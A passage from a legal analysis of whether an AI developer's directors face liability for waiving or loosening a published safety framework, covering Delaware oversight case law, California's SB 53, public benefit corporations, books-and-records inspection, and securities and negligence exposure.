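The directors would ask the court to dismiss the case, citing *Marriott*, *Narachi* and *Bingle*. The stockholder would try to distinguish all three. In *Marriott*, managers were working on the problem. In *Narachi*, Orexigen's board had not approved the plan, and in *Bingle*, nobody had told SolarWinds's directors about the password. Wexcombe's directors had made the rule, knew that the company was breaking it, and did nothing. If any claim about business risk can succeed, it might be one like this.

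Even so, the directors would probably win. A ruling against them would go beyond what any Delaware court had done when *Bingle* was decided, and a judge would have another reason to hesitate because criminals caused the loss. The stockholder's case would be even weaker if the directors had received the same report without having adopted the framework, because the argument based on a known duty would be much less persuasive.

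If Wexcombe is large enough for SB 53 to apply, the head of safety's report becomes evidence that the company is breaking the law. The stockholder still has to show that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, which the *Marriott* stockholder could not do.

According to Stanford Law School's post, a board that knew about SB 53 and ignored it has a bad faith problem, but a board whose lawyers never told it about the statute does not. Wexcombe's directors would have trouble claiming that they were never told. Their company publishes its framework because California requires it to, and a competent general counsel would have told them so before they voted.

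Once the stockholder has shown that knowledge, the case looks much more like *Clovis*. It would look similar if the directors had left the framework with management but received the same report, because the statute would require Wexcombe to follow the framework either way. On this point, a law like SB 53 strongly supports the view that the board's vote changes little.

The statute does make it more important who can grant exceptions. Suppose Wexcombe's published framework lets the chief executive waive a safeguard. If he or she does so, releasing the model without that safeguard could comply with the framework, and so with the law. If the board reserves waivers to itself and the company changes the published framework to match, the same release without the board's approval is a violation.

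If the published framework instead allows no exceptions, even a waiver from the board would not make the release lawful. Directors who met the next morning and carefully approved a sixty-day waiver would have approved a violation, and the business judgment rule does not protect a decision to break the law. A board that wants to be able to grant waivers should therefore say so in the published framework as well as in its own resolution.

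### What remains uncertain

No Delaware court has decided whether violating a framework covered by SB 53 is the kind of illegality that supports an oversight claim. Directors might argue that the company wrote the rule itself and that California is only enforcing the company's promise. *Clovis* suggests this argument would fail, because the company in that case had also chosen the criteria that the law then required it to follow.

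It can also be hard to tell whether a company has broken its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Directors who receive such a report can reasonably believe that their company is obeying the law. If they do, they are not acting in bad faith, even if a court later reads the framework differently.

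Vague rules therefore protect directors, and SB 53 gives companies a reason to prefer them. The laws in *Marriott* were so general that directors could easily miss a violation. A framework that forbids releasing a particular kind of model below Security Level 3 is far more specific, and SB 53 requires the company to obey it. Developers can reduce the risk by promising less or by describing what they "plan" to do. The statute also lets them revise a framework, but they must publish and explain any important change.

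A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. A fine this small might lead a judge to doubt that the violation was serious, particularly under the TransUnion ruling, which refers to legal violations "so obvious and material" that ignoring them is bad faith. But directors could owe more than the fine, because in an oversight suit the company seeks the losses that their bad faith caused. At Wexcombe, those would include the cost of the theft.

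The state laws might not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, a developer outside the EU's rules would be back in the position of the smaller Wexcombe. Its directors could again argue that a broken safety policy was a business problem, and a stockholder would have to persuade a judge that the board's vote had made it more than a business problem.

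## When does a decision to loosen the policy earn deference?

Directors who think their framework is too strict can amend it, or waive it for one model, before anyone breaks it. If they do this properly, the company has not broken its rule, and a stockholder who objects has to challenge a board decision, which the business judgment rule usually protects.

Directors get the protection by voting to loosen the framework, whether or not the board ever adopted it. Wexcombe's directors could leave the framework to the executives and still vote on a particular exception. Adoption matters because every exception then goes to the board.

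Directors receive deference if they actually made a decision, had adequate information, had no disabling personal interest, and acted in good faith and for a lawful purpose. A court presumes most of this in their favor, so a stockholder who sues has to plead facts that suggest otherwise. Good records still matter, because the stockholder will look for those facts in the board's papers.

### Exceptions at McDonald's

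Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors on March 1, 2023, five weeks after ruling that the company's officers owe a duty of oversight. The dismissal opinion is more useful than the earlier one to a board that wants to loosen a policy.

Laster accepted that the directors had seen red flags by the end of 2018. Besides the workers' complaints and strike, they had learned that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had harassed employees. During 2019 they and the company's managers brought in outside experts, rewrote the harassment policy, expanded training, set up a hotline for restaurant workers and stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration.

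Laster held that choosing how to respond to a red flag is a decision that courts presume directors make loyally, in good faith and on an informed basis. A stockholder who objects to the response generally has to show bad faith. The general counsel reported another round of similar complaints in May 2019, but this did not change the outcome, because directors have to make a good faith effort and cannot guarantee success.

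The opinion also covers exceptions to a company's own rules. McDonald's had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment. In November 2018, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap at a party, in front of more than thirty colleagues. The three directors on the audit committee accepted the chief executive's proposal to keep Fairhurst, cut his target bonus for the year in half, and have him sign a last-chance letter.

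The stockholders also objected to an earlier exception. When the board promoted Steve Easterbrook to chief executive in 2015, it knew he was in a relationship with a public relations consultant, which allegedly broke the company's dating policy. The directors accepted an assurance that the consultant would stop working on the McDonald's account, and allegedly never checked whether that happened.

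Laster found that the business judgment rule protected both decisions. "A board has authority to authorize exceptions to corporate policies," he wrote, and an exception may be unwise without suggesting any breach of duty.

This is probably the closest Delaware authority for a board that waives part of a safety framework. Both exceptions concerned how to treat one executive, and a judge might look harder at an exception that put many lives at risk. But Laster's reasoning does not depend on the subject of the policy.

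### What the board's record has to show

**The directors must actually make a decision.** The minutes should record what they changed, for which model, from what date and for how long, and how each director voted. A discussion that ends without a vote is not a waiver. If Wexcombe's directors hear that a launch will go ahead below Security Level 3 and "note" the plan, a stockholder can argue that they decided nothing. The decision must also come from the body with authority to make it. Three directors on a committee could make an exception at McDonald's, but Wexcombe's resolution reserves waivers to the full board, so a committee's approval would leave the release unauthorized.

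Courts are lenient about whether directors had **adequate information**. In October 2019 the McDonald's board learned that Easterbrook was in a prohibited relationship with an employee. Its outside lawyers questioned only the two people involved and did not search Easterbrook's company email. After eight days, the directors decided to negotiate his departure without cause, which let him keep compensation that the company valued at about $47.5 million. The next year, a fuller investigation found relationships with three more employees, and photographs of them in his company email account. McDonald's sued, and Easterbrook agreed to give back or forfeit cash and stock worth $105 million.

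Laster thought the directors' judgment that they knew enough was probably "a poor one", but that it could not make them liable. How much information to gather before deciding is a business judgment, since gathering more takes time and money. A stockholder must show gross negligence, which in Delaware corporate law is close to recklessness, and even then the exculpation clause protects the directors from damages.

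A badly informed vote to loosen a safety framework is therefore unlikely to cost an honest director money. The record should still show the test results, what the head of safety recommended, what alternatives the directors considered and which experts they relied on. Directors who avoided asking for the test results would look as if they did not want to know, which is evidence of bad faith. The McDonald's board kept no formal minutes of its first two meetings about Easterbrook. Laster did not hold this against the directors, but he warned that missing minutes can arouse suspicion and leave directors without a record, made at the time, of what they did.

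The business judgment rule protects a decision only if a majority of the board has no disabling interest in it. A director has a disabling interest if he or she gains something from the decision that other stockholders do not, or owes loyalty to someone who does. Owning stock that rises along with everyone else's is not a conflict. The court assesses each director separately. If there is no majority without such an interest, the court applies entire fairness, a much stricter test under which the directors must prove that the process and the price were fair.

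Suppose that Wexcombe's chief executive and co-founder will each receive a bonus if the next model launches by December, and that a new investor has offered to buy out the two venture funds, but no one else, on the same condition. Four of the seven directors would then either have a personal stake in waiving Level 3 or owe loyalty to a fund that has one. The directors would lose the presumption in their favor, though the "fair price" of a waived safeguard is hard to determine because courts developed that test for business deals.

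The three outside directors could not fix this by voting without the others, because the resolution requires a vote of the full board. A better resolution would let a committee of disinterested directors decide whenever most of the board has a stake in the outcome. The minutes should record what each director disclosed and who left the room.

**Good faith.** Directors act in bad faith if they deliberately act for some purpose other than the company's interests. Laster quotes a much older opinion that lists greed, envy, revenge, shame and pride as possible causes. A judge can also infer bad faith from a decision that has no rational explanation. But beating a competitor to market is a normal reason for an ordinary company to loosen a policy, and directors who act on it should say so. If the minutes record a technical excuse that the test results contradict, a stockholder can argue that the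 directors were hiding their real motive.

The directors should also explain what has changed since they adopted the rule. Laster relied partly on McDonald's own ranking of its risks when he decided that harassment was a critical risk there, writing, "The Company said it." He added that a failure to respond properly suggests bad faith more readily when the warning concerns a central compliance risk. A stockholder suing Wexcombe's directors would likewise quote the framework's description of biological weapons to show that the risk was central. The directors could respond by pointing to new test results, better safeguards or a different view of the danger, but not to minutes that mention only the launch date.

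A bad motive remains difficult to prove. Laster observed that people tend to persuade themselves that what benefits them is right, and that someone who is fully persuaded is acting in subjective good faith.

### A lawful purpose

Directors get no deference for a decision to break the law for profit, however careful and disinterested they are. The usual authority is *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011). In April 2010, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. An investigation commissioned by the state's governor blamed poor ventilation, badly maintained water sprays and a failure to control coal dust, all covered by safety rules.

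Massey's directors had seen safety problems before. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that had killed two miners. The same year it settled an earlier derivative suit by creating a board safety committee that would report every quarter. Safety citations kept rising, and in 2009 federal inspectors issued 10,653 citations and orders against the company. Its chief executive, Don Blankenship, told a crowd that politicians had "no idea how to improve miner safety".

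The directors pointed to the committee and to figures that put Massey's rate of violations near the industry average. Strine, then a trial judge, still thought the stockholders' claims would survive a motion to dismiss. He wrote that directors who know their company keeps breaking the law cannot rely on "the appearance of compliance motion", and that directors who deliberately make money for the company by illegal means are disloyal to it. Directors can lobby to change a law they think is foolish, but they must try to obey it in the meantime. Strine added that directors who honestly try to comply and fail are still protected.

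Strine made these strong statements while deciding whether to block Massey's sale to a rival, which he refused to do. According to *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig*, Potter Anderson's summary of a later ruling, the court dismissed the derivative claims in 2017 because the stockholders had lost the right to bring them when the sale closed. No court ever decided whether Massey's directors had acted in bad faith.

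### Regions Bank's slow response

Massey's directors were accused of going along with a defiant chief executive, whereas the Regions directors in *Brewer v. Turner* (McCormick, 2025) had taken several sensible steps. From August 2018 until July 2021, Regions, a bank based in Alabama, charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money when they made a purchase but not when the bank processed it. It later paid $191 million in refunds and penalties under a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

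The board and its committees had discussed overdrafts since February 2019, when they expanded an internal working group's role to include them. In October 2019 two committees resolved to change the order in which the bank processed payments. The next month the directors received a draft lawsuit from Jeffrey Lee, a former deputy general counsel, who said that the overdraft fees were illegal and that Regions had fired him for objecting to them. The company settled with Lee and hired a law firm to review the practice. In December the directors heard that the changes would take another 14 to 18 months. The fees continued for about twenty months after Lee's warning.

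This resembles the record that later protected Boeing's directors, who had also received reports of a problem and management's plans to fix it. McCormick nevertheless refused to dismiss the claims against the directors who had been on the board at the time. She found it reasonably conceivable that they had deliberately kept the illegal fees going to give the bank time to find other revenue, as Lee had alleged and the Bureau had concluded. Regions denied wrongdoing, and the stockholder still has to prove her case.

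The directors' main evidence of a proper response was the law firm's review. Weinstein, Richter and Ranga explain in *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices* that Regions so heavily redacted the papers it gave the stockholder that nobody could tell what the firm had advised. McCormick would not assume that the advice had been good or that the board had followed it. Lee had also alleged that the working group had no power to stop the fees and that an outside consultant was supposed to find ways to increase fee revenue.

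Weinstein and colleagues, who advise companies, call the decision somewhat expansive because courts had usually left the timing of a response to the board. McCormick did not think her decision was novel. Reynolds (2025) reports in *Chancellor Rules Bank Directors Who Didn't Act on Illegal Overdraft Issue Face Liability* that when she refused to allow an early appeal, she noted that her court had dismissed nearly 80 percent of derivative oversight claims since *Marchand*. The Delaware Supreme Court also refused the appeal in December, in *John M. Turner, Jr. v. Katherine Richards Brewer*, written by Seitz (2025).

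The Regions and McDonald's rulings are compatible. McDonald's could not end harassment in thousands of restaurants by passing a resolution, and nobody claimed that its directors let it continue for profit. Regions could have stopped charging the fees much sooner, according to the Bureau, and allegedly waited because they brought in money.

A safety waiver can resemble either case. If no statute requires Wexcombe to follow its framework, the directors may keep a model on sale during the security work because they need the revenue, which is an ordinary business reason. If a statute does require it and the published framework allows no exceptions, the same reason would be among the most damaging they could record in the minutes, because it would show that they knew the release was illegal and let it continue for the money.

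### Enron's waivers

Enron, the energy trading company, had a code of ethics that barred executives from profiting from other businesses that dealt with Enron, unless top management decided the arrangement would not harm the company. In June 1999 the board approved an exception for Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, who wanted to run an investment partnership that would trade with Enron. In October it approved another for a second, larger partnership.

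Enron's directors seem to have met several of the conditions for deference. They voted, and they knew about the conflict of interest, which was Fastow's and not their own. As controls, they required two other senior executives to review every deal between Enron and the partnerships, and a board committee to review the deals once a year.

Enron collapsed in December 2001, after using deals with the partnerships to hide losses and debt. An investigating committee of its board, led by William Powers, reported in February 2002 that the controls had not been rigorous enough and that neither management nor the board had carried them out properly. Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships. The directors did not ask him how much he had made until October 2001, when he told two of them the total was about $45 million. In July 2002 a Senate subcommittee concluded that the board had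 knowingly allowed improper conflicts of interest and failed to protect stockholders from unfair dealing.

Ten Enron directors later paid investors $13 million of their own money, but the investors' case was about misleading accounts and sales of stock, so we can't infer from the payment whether a court would have deferred to the waivers. Enron was also an Oregon corporation, so Delaware's courts would not have had final authority over its directors' duties.

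If a Delaware judge had reviewed the June 1999 vote by itself, the directors might well have won. Their conduct over the next two years was harder to defend. A board that grants a conditional waiver must then oversee the conditions, and if it stops checking them, it can no longer rely on the judgment it exercised when it voted. Wexcombe's sixty-day waiver was conditional on a weekly report and limits on access to the model's weights, so the minutes of later meetings need to show that somebody read the reports.

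### Public benefit corporations

Wexcombe is an ordinary company, so its directors can loosen a safety rule simply because they honestly believe doing so will make the company more valuable. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must pursue a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's named benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

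Section 365 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. It does not set how much weight each gets. An informed and disinterested decision about the balance satisfies a director's duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict. Unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not acted in bad faith for purposes of exculpation, and so should owe no damages for that mistake.

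Loosening a framework to keep up with competitors is well within what section 365 allows. Directors can count lost revenue as harm to stockholders and argue that the public benefit suffers if a careful company falls behind. The minutes should show that they considered people outside the company, such as the possible victims of an attack, because section 365 requires it. If they did, their decision to launch would be hard to challenge. The statute would not protect them if they had ignored a red flag or knowingly broken the law.

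OpenAI's directors have less discretion to loosen a safety policy. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object if it met several conditions. One is that on safety and security issues, the for-profit company's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the stockholders' financial interests.

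This term removes the simplest reason for loosening a framework. If OpenAI's board relaxed a safeguard and the minutes cited market share or an upcoming share sale, they would show the directors weighing something they had agreed not to weigh. A director who knew of the term and ignored it would look much like someone consciously disregarding a duty. Section 365 might not protect that director, because it covers decisions about how to balance competing interests, and the directors are not supposed to balance interests on these questions. The term is also hard to reconcile with the statute's instruction to consider all three interests, and a court may have to decide how to apply both.

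The directors could still use the mission to justify responding to competition. They could conclude that if OpenAI held back a model, less careful developers would take the lead and humanity would be worse off. On Laster's account of good faith, it would be enough that they sincerely believed this, even if the belief also suited the company's finances. I expect a court would defer to a well-documented argument of this kind, but the term does require the directors to make it. A rival's recent launch would no longer be a sufficient reason unless they explained why it mattered to anyone besides stockholders.

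### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's removal of its original commitment to pause is a useful test case because the company explained the decision publicly. Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Executives therefore could not have made the change alone.

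Besides arguing that the least careful developers would set the pace, Anthropic gave reasons drawn from experience. Its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and one company probably could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that no one would have benefited if Anthropic had stopped training models while competitors went ahead.

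Critics can reasonably reply that the original promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold under exactly this pressure. That is a serious objection to the policy change but a weak basis for a claim against the directors. Anthropic's reasons for the change are rational and concern both the public benefit and the business, which section 365 lets the directors weigh. Anthropic also announced the change openly. To have a viable claim, a stockholder would need specific facts about what information the directors had or about a conflict beyond owning stock, and outsiders cannot see either.

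The analysis would change if Anthropic had been required to pause, had failed to do so, and had then removed the requirement. Nothing in the company's public explanation suggests that this happened. The pace of revision carries a smaller risk. With five versions in about five months, directors could start approving changes without considering them, and a stockholder could then argue that some of those votes were not real decisions.

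### Three sets of minutes

The timing of a vote affects how a court is likely to see it. Suppose Wexcombe's board has adopted the framework, no statute requires the company to follow it, and a criminal group eventually steals the new model's weights.

In one version, the directors loosen the rule while the model is still in training:

> The head of safety presented test results for the last three models and opposed the change; her memorandum is attached. An outside security firm estimated that reaching Level 3 would take fourteen months. The chief executive and the co-founder disclosed bonuses tied to the launch and left the meeting. The board discussed the risk of theft and the cost of delay. It voted four to one to replace Level 3 with Level 2 and the six further measures listed in Appendix B, with a review in six months.

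These directors should win, because four of the seven had no stake in the launch and voted for the change after hearing the best case against it. A stockholder who sues after the theft will find plenty to quote in the dissent and the memorandum, but both also show that the board took the question seriously. Directors are not liable "merely because a general risk materialized", as Zurn wrote in dismissing the second Boeing case. These directors would weaken their position by skipping the review in six months.

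In another version, the board votes on the night before the launch, after tests show that the model is over the threshold:

> The board met by telephone at 9 p.m. for thirty-five minutes. The chief executive reported that a competitor had released a similar model and that customers were leaving. The head of safety reported that the model could give significant help with biological weapons and that Level 3 was four months away. The board waived the requirement for sixty days, limited access to the weights to twelve employees, and asked for a weekly report.

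This process is worse, but it is probably still protected. The directors knew the central fact, heard from the person who had run the tests, and attached conditions. A stockholder would argue that thirty-five minutes is too little for a danger of this kind, but that is an argument about care, which exculpation covers. The chief executive and the co-founder should have disclosed their bonuses and left the meeting, but the other five directors could have carried the vote without them.

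The larger risk comes when the waiver expires after sixty days. If the board forgets to extend it, the model will be on sale without permission, and every director will know that Level 3 was months away. It would be safer for the board to put the expiry date on the agenda of a scheduled meeting when it grants the waiver.

In the last version, the chief executive releases the model without asking, and the head of safety tells the directors the same day. They do nothing for five weeks. Then they meet:

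> The board approved a revised safety framework, effective the first of last month. The revised framework requires Level 2 for models with biological capabilities.

The effective date falls before the release. The minutes contain no reference to the release or the warning, and no reason for the change. The directors have decided to change the rule, but backdating the change does not turn five weeks of silence into a decision. The vote also makes their position worse, because it suggests they knew there had been a breach and wanted the record to show otherwise.

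The directors could have changed the rule at that meeting and still had a reasonable defense. The minutes would have had to record that the release was unauthorized, why the board was leaving the model on sale and how it was dealing with the chief executive's conduct, and the new rule would have had to apply only from that day. Under the McDonald's ruling, a court would presume that the directors had responded in good faith, even if they were lenient with the chief executive. That response would give them less protection for the five weeks before the meeting. If the thieves took the weights during that time, the stockholder's claim would concern the period between the warning and the theft, when the directors did nothing.

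## How investors, injured people and regulators can use the record

The first of those minutes, with the head of safety's memorandum attached, would help Wexcombe's directors in Delaware. But if someone used the stolen model in an attack, a victim's lawyer could read the same memorandum to a jury as proof that the company's own expert had warned it. Investors who bought Wexcombe stock after the vote could compare the minutes with what the company was still telling the public.

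A derivative suit targets the directors, but misled investors, injured people and regulators usually bring claims against the company. A director is liable to them only for what he or she personally did, said or knowingly allowed. Many of these claims depend on what the company published and would exist even if the board had never voted on the policy.

### What stockholders can see before they sue

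Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect the company's books and records. Investigating wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the stockholder has a credible basis for suspecting it. Stockholders use inspection to find the specific facts that a derivative complaint needs. They can also inspect the records of private companies such as Wexcombe, not only listed ones.

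Stockholders have sometimes obtained directors' emails by demanding to inspect company records, although Morris James (2026), a Delaware law firm, notes that informal materials were already the exception before the legislature amended the inspection statute in March 2025. The amendment, SB 21, made them even harder to get. *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025) lists the nine categories of record that a stockholder who meets the basic requirements can now obtain. They include minutes of board and committee meetings, records of board actions, and materials given to directors "in connection with actions taken". A stockholder who wants anything else must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential.

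A company without minutes loses some of this protection, because the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent". Unation, a local events website, allegedly refused to show its chief executive, Robert Moran, financial statements and other core records. He resigned, demanded the records as a stockholder and sued. No lawyer appeared for Unation. Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, inferred that some of the records probably did not exist and ordered the company to produce documents that would give a reasonable reader substantially the same information.

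If Wexcombe's directors approved a waiver by text message and nobody wrote minutes, a stockholder would have a good argument for seeing the texts. If they instead voted at a meeting and kept full minutes, the stockholder would normally get the minutes and the papers behind the vote, and would struggle to get more. The statute also lets a company require that everything it hands over be treated as part of any later complaint, so a judge can also read the pages that help the directors.

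SB 21 favors formal adoption for a board that does its work. After adoption, the board votes on each waiver and amendment, which produces the records that stockholders can most easily inspect and that directors most want a judge to read. But SB 21 can also reward an uninvolved board. If management owns the framework and the head of safety reports only to the chief executive, those reports are not board materials, and a stockholder may not see them before suing. The directors would then rely on minutes with little about their company's main danger, as Blue Bell's directors did.

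Courts have only begun to interpret the amendments. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) describes another magistrate's ruling from December 2025, which applied the new limits to a stockholder who wanted to value shares. Wright interpreted two of the new requirements leniently. A demand needs only enough detail for the company to understand the purpose and know which documents to find, and the required link between the records and the purpose is no stricter than before. But Unation defaulted, so no one argued against these interpretations. Wright also noted that a constitutional challenge to SB 21, then before the Delaware Supreme Court, concerned other parts of the act and should not affect inspection demands made after the act became law.

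Formal minutes protect a company only while they look reliable. Skadden's *Hindsight is 2020* (2026) reports that a magistrate let a stockholder in Paramount, the media company, see informal board materials because a *New York Times* article contradicted the minutes. That ruling applied the old statute, but a stockholder could use the same kind of contradiction to argue a compelling need under the new one.

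In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery found a credible basis to investigate how the board of Dayforce, a software company, had deliberated over a merger, according to Mondaq's *Another Minute About Minutes* (2026). The court noted that Dayforce had already produced 54 documents, including formal board materials.

### Wells Fargo's interview rule

In March 2020, Wells Fargo announced that it was expanding a rule on job interviews. For most American jobs paying more than $100,000, at least half of the interviewees had to be diverse, which the bank defined to include racial minorities, women, LGBTQ people, veterans and people with disabilities. The bank had paid large settlements over discrimination, and investors were pressing it to do better. It described the rule in its annual report, its proxy statements and testimony to the Senate, and said that 91 percent of covered openings had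 met it by the end of 2020.

Employees later said that many of the interviews were shams. According to the investors' complaint, managers interviewed diverse candidates for jobs they had already promised to someone else. One recruiter estimated that this happened with 70 to 80 percent of commercial banking openings. If that is true, the bank could report excellent compliance with the rule even though the rule was achieving very little.

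The board received some warning. In February 2021 a Black applicant, Phillip Miller, emailed the directors' public address. He complained that a hiring manager had said he didn't "sound black", and he asked whether the bank had interviewed him only to meet its target. Management investigated and found the discrimination allegations unsubstantiated, but a board committee did not hear about the email until December. Separately, a wealth management executive, Joseph Bruno, described fake interviews in an email to more than 250 employees, including the chief executive, Charles Scharf. The *New York Times* published Bruno's account in May 2022. The bank suspended the rule on June 6, and three days later the paper reported a criminal investigation.

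Stockholders had inspected nearly 7,000 pages of board-level documents before they filed their combined derivative complaint in federal court in San Francisco. They accused the directors of failing to oversee both hiring and mortgage lending, where the bank had approved 47 percent of Black homeowners' refinancing applications in 2020 and 72 percent of white homeowners'. They also accused the directors of securities fraud. Judge Trina Thompson, applying Delaware law to the oversight claims, divided the case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Wells Fargo & Company Hiring Practices Derivative Litigation* (2024):

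| Claim against the directors | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| They had no reporting system | Dismissed | Went ahead |
| They ignored red flags | Dismissed | Not decided |
| Securities fraud | Went ahead | Dismissed |

The oversight claims about hiring failed because of the board's record. From the fall of 2020, the directors had received diversity updates at every regular meeting, so they had not utterly failed to set up a reporting system. Thompson accepted that the newspaper articles were red flags, but the board had responded to them. The bank suspended the rule, the directors met to discuss what had gone wrong, and a committee reviewed a plan to fix it.

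The stockholders also pointed to a 2020 report to the board's risk committee, which recorded 201 substantiated complaints of harassment, discrimination and retaliation in one quarter, above the bank's own upper limit of 116. Thompson thought this was too loosely connected to the sham interviews to be a red flag. Zurn later treated Boeing's limit on debris similarly.

Then the same record counted against the directors. A plaintiff alleging securities fraud has to show that the defendant made a materially misleading statement and either intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless. Thompson inferred that a majority of the board had known enough, because the directors received regular reports on hiring, Miller had written to them, and the company's public filings described the board and its human resources committee as "fully engaged" in overseeing diversity.

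The result on lending was almost the reverse. Board and committee records contained only one discussion of fair lending compliance between August 2020 and April 2022, so the claim that the board had no reporting system survived. The fraud claim failed because the stockholders had not shown that the people who made the statements about lending knew those statements were misleading.

Thompson's inference about what the directors knew of the sham interviews is open to criticism. It relied heavily on one applicant's email, and management had told a committee that the email's claims were unfounded. Regular updates on diversity may not have revealed that interviews were fake. A stricter judge might have dismissed the claim. The D&O Diary observed that federal courts seemed more receptive to oversight claims than Delaware's courts, and that investors were suing companies that publicized their good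 intentions but not companies that lagged behind.

A parallel class action by investors named the bank, Scharf and two other executives, but no outside directors. The bank argued that it had promised only to interview diverse candidates and had done so. Judge Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *SEB Investment Management AB v. Wells Fargo & Company* (2024), reasoning that the bank had presented the rule as a way to diversify its workforce, so a reasonable investor would expect the bank to apply it in a way that could have that effect.

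An AI developer could face the same argument if it ran every test its framework required but designed the tests so that no model would ever fail. Investors could claim that the developer had misled them about safety even if it truthfully said it had run the tests. Their claim would arise from the developer publishing the framework. The fraud claims in the two Wells Fargo rulings did not depend on the board having voted for the interview rule, although the board's reports helped show what the directors knew.

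### Who paid in the Wells Fargo cases

The class action settled for $85 million in cash shortly before the court was to hear arguments on whether it should go to trial. The judge gave final approval on May 21, 2026, according to *Court Approves $85 Million Settlement in Wells Fargo Diversity Hiring Suit* (2026), an announcement by the investors' lawyers, Kessler Topaz. Law360's *SEB Investment Management AB et al v. Wells Fargo & Company* reports that the bank agreed to pay.

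The derivative settlement had won final approval six days earlier. Under the terms described in *In re Wells Fargo & Company Hiring Practices Derivative Litigation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the bank will create a $100 million fund to help low- and moderate-income borrowers with mortgages and run the program for at least three years. The directors' insurance pays the bank $10 million, and the terms do not require any director to pay personally. The stockholders' lawyers asked for another $27.5 million in fees and expenses.

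The suit was brought on the bank's behalf against its directors, yet the settlement committed the bank to spend ten times what it received from their insurance. The mortgage fund may do a lot of good, but it hardly penalizes the directors. Because the settlement covered lending as well as hiring, we also can't tell from it what the claims about the interview rule were worth.

The case still took up the directors' time and exposed them to possible liability. After the 2024 ruling, the stockholders' lawyers took or defended 16 depositions and analyzed about 1.5 million pages, and the case settled only months before trial. SB 21 does not limit discovery of this kind.

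### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

SolarWinds's directors defeated the derivative suit over the company's 2020 hack partly because no law required it to manage cybersecurity in a particular way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not need such a law when it sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, because it alleged that they had deceived investors about the company's security. The SEC did not sue any of the outside directors.

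Much of the case concerned a "Security Statement" on the company's website, which described strong passwords, limits on employees' access to systems, and other good practices. The SEC alleged that internal documents contradicted this statement. In one presentation, Brown had warned that the company's security left critical assets very vulnerable.

In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed most of the case. He rejected the theory that weak cybersecurity violated a rule on internal accounting controls, a theory that would have given the SEC broad power to police companies' security. He also dismissed claims about press releases and blog posts, which he considered too vague to mislead investors, and about how SolarWinds had disclosed the attack. But he let the fraud claims over the Security Statement proceed. Although SolarWinds had written the statement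 for customers, investors could read it too, and its descriptions of passwords and access controls were specific enough to be false.

The SEC dropped its case against SolarWinds and Brown in November 2025 and cannot bring it again. The defendants paid nothing to end it. The SEC said that it had used its discretion in dismissing the case and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, so the 2024 ruling remains the best guide to how a court might treat a published safety policy.

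Investors can check a developer's published claim that "we do not release models above this threshold below Security Level 3", whereas "we take security seriously" gives them little to check. Specific commitments therefore make a framework both more useful to the public and easier to use in a fraud case. For companies covered by SB 53, materially misleading statements about complying with the framework also violate that statute.

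The two bodies of law can treat Wexcombe's sixty-day waiver differently. If the company still states on its website that it never releases such a model below Level 3, the minutes that protect the directors in Delaware also prove that they all knew the website was wrong. An investor who bought stock during those sixty days could sue Wexcombe. To hold a director personally liable, the investor would have to connect that director to the misleading statement, for example by showing that he or she approved it for use in selling the stock or controlled the company's communications with investors. Publishing the waiver on the day of the vote would remove most of this risk.

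### A company's own rules in an injury suit

Injured people who sue for negligence have to show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury. They do not need to prove bad faith. The business judgment rule and the demand futility requirement do not apply, because injured people are suing for their own loss.

A defendant's internal rules can help prove negligence. A rule shows that the company knew of the danger, and may show that a precaution was practical. It is also some evidence of what a careful business would do. Courts generally agree that breaking such a rule is not automatically negligent, since the law sets the standard of care and a company may ask more of its employees than the law does. They disagree about whether a jury should hear about the rule.

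Minnesota's Supreme Court gave the classic argument for keeping a company's internal rules out of evidence in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), a streetcar case. It reasoned that if a company's own rules could raise its legal standard of care, the most cautious companies would face the strictest standard, and a sensible business would write no rules. New York takes a middle position. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), its highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence when the rule requires more than reasonable care.

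California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, has law more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the state's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider an employer's safety rules as evidence of what due care requires. The jury can still decide that the rules required more than reasonable care.

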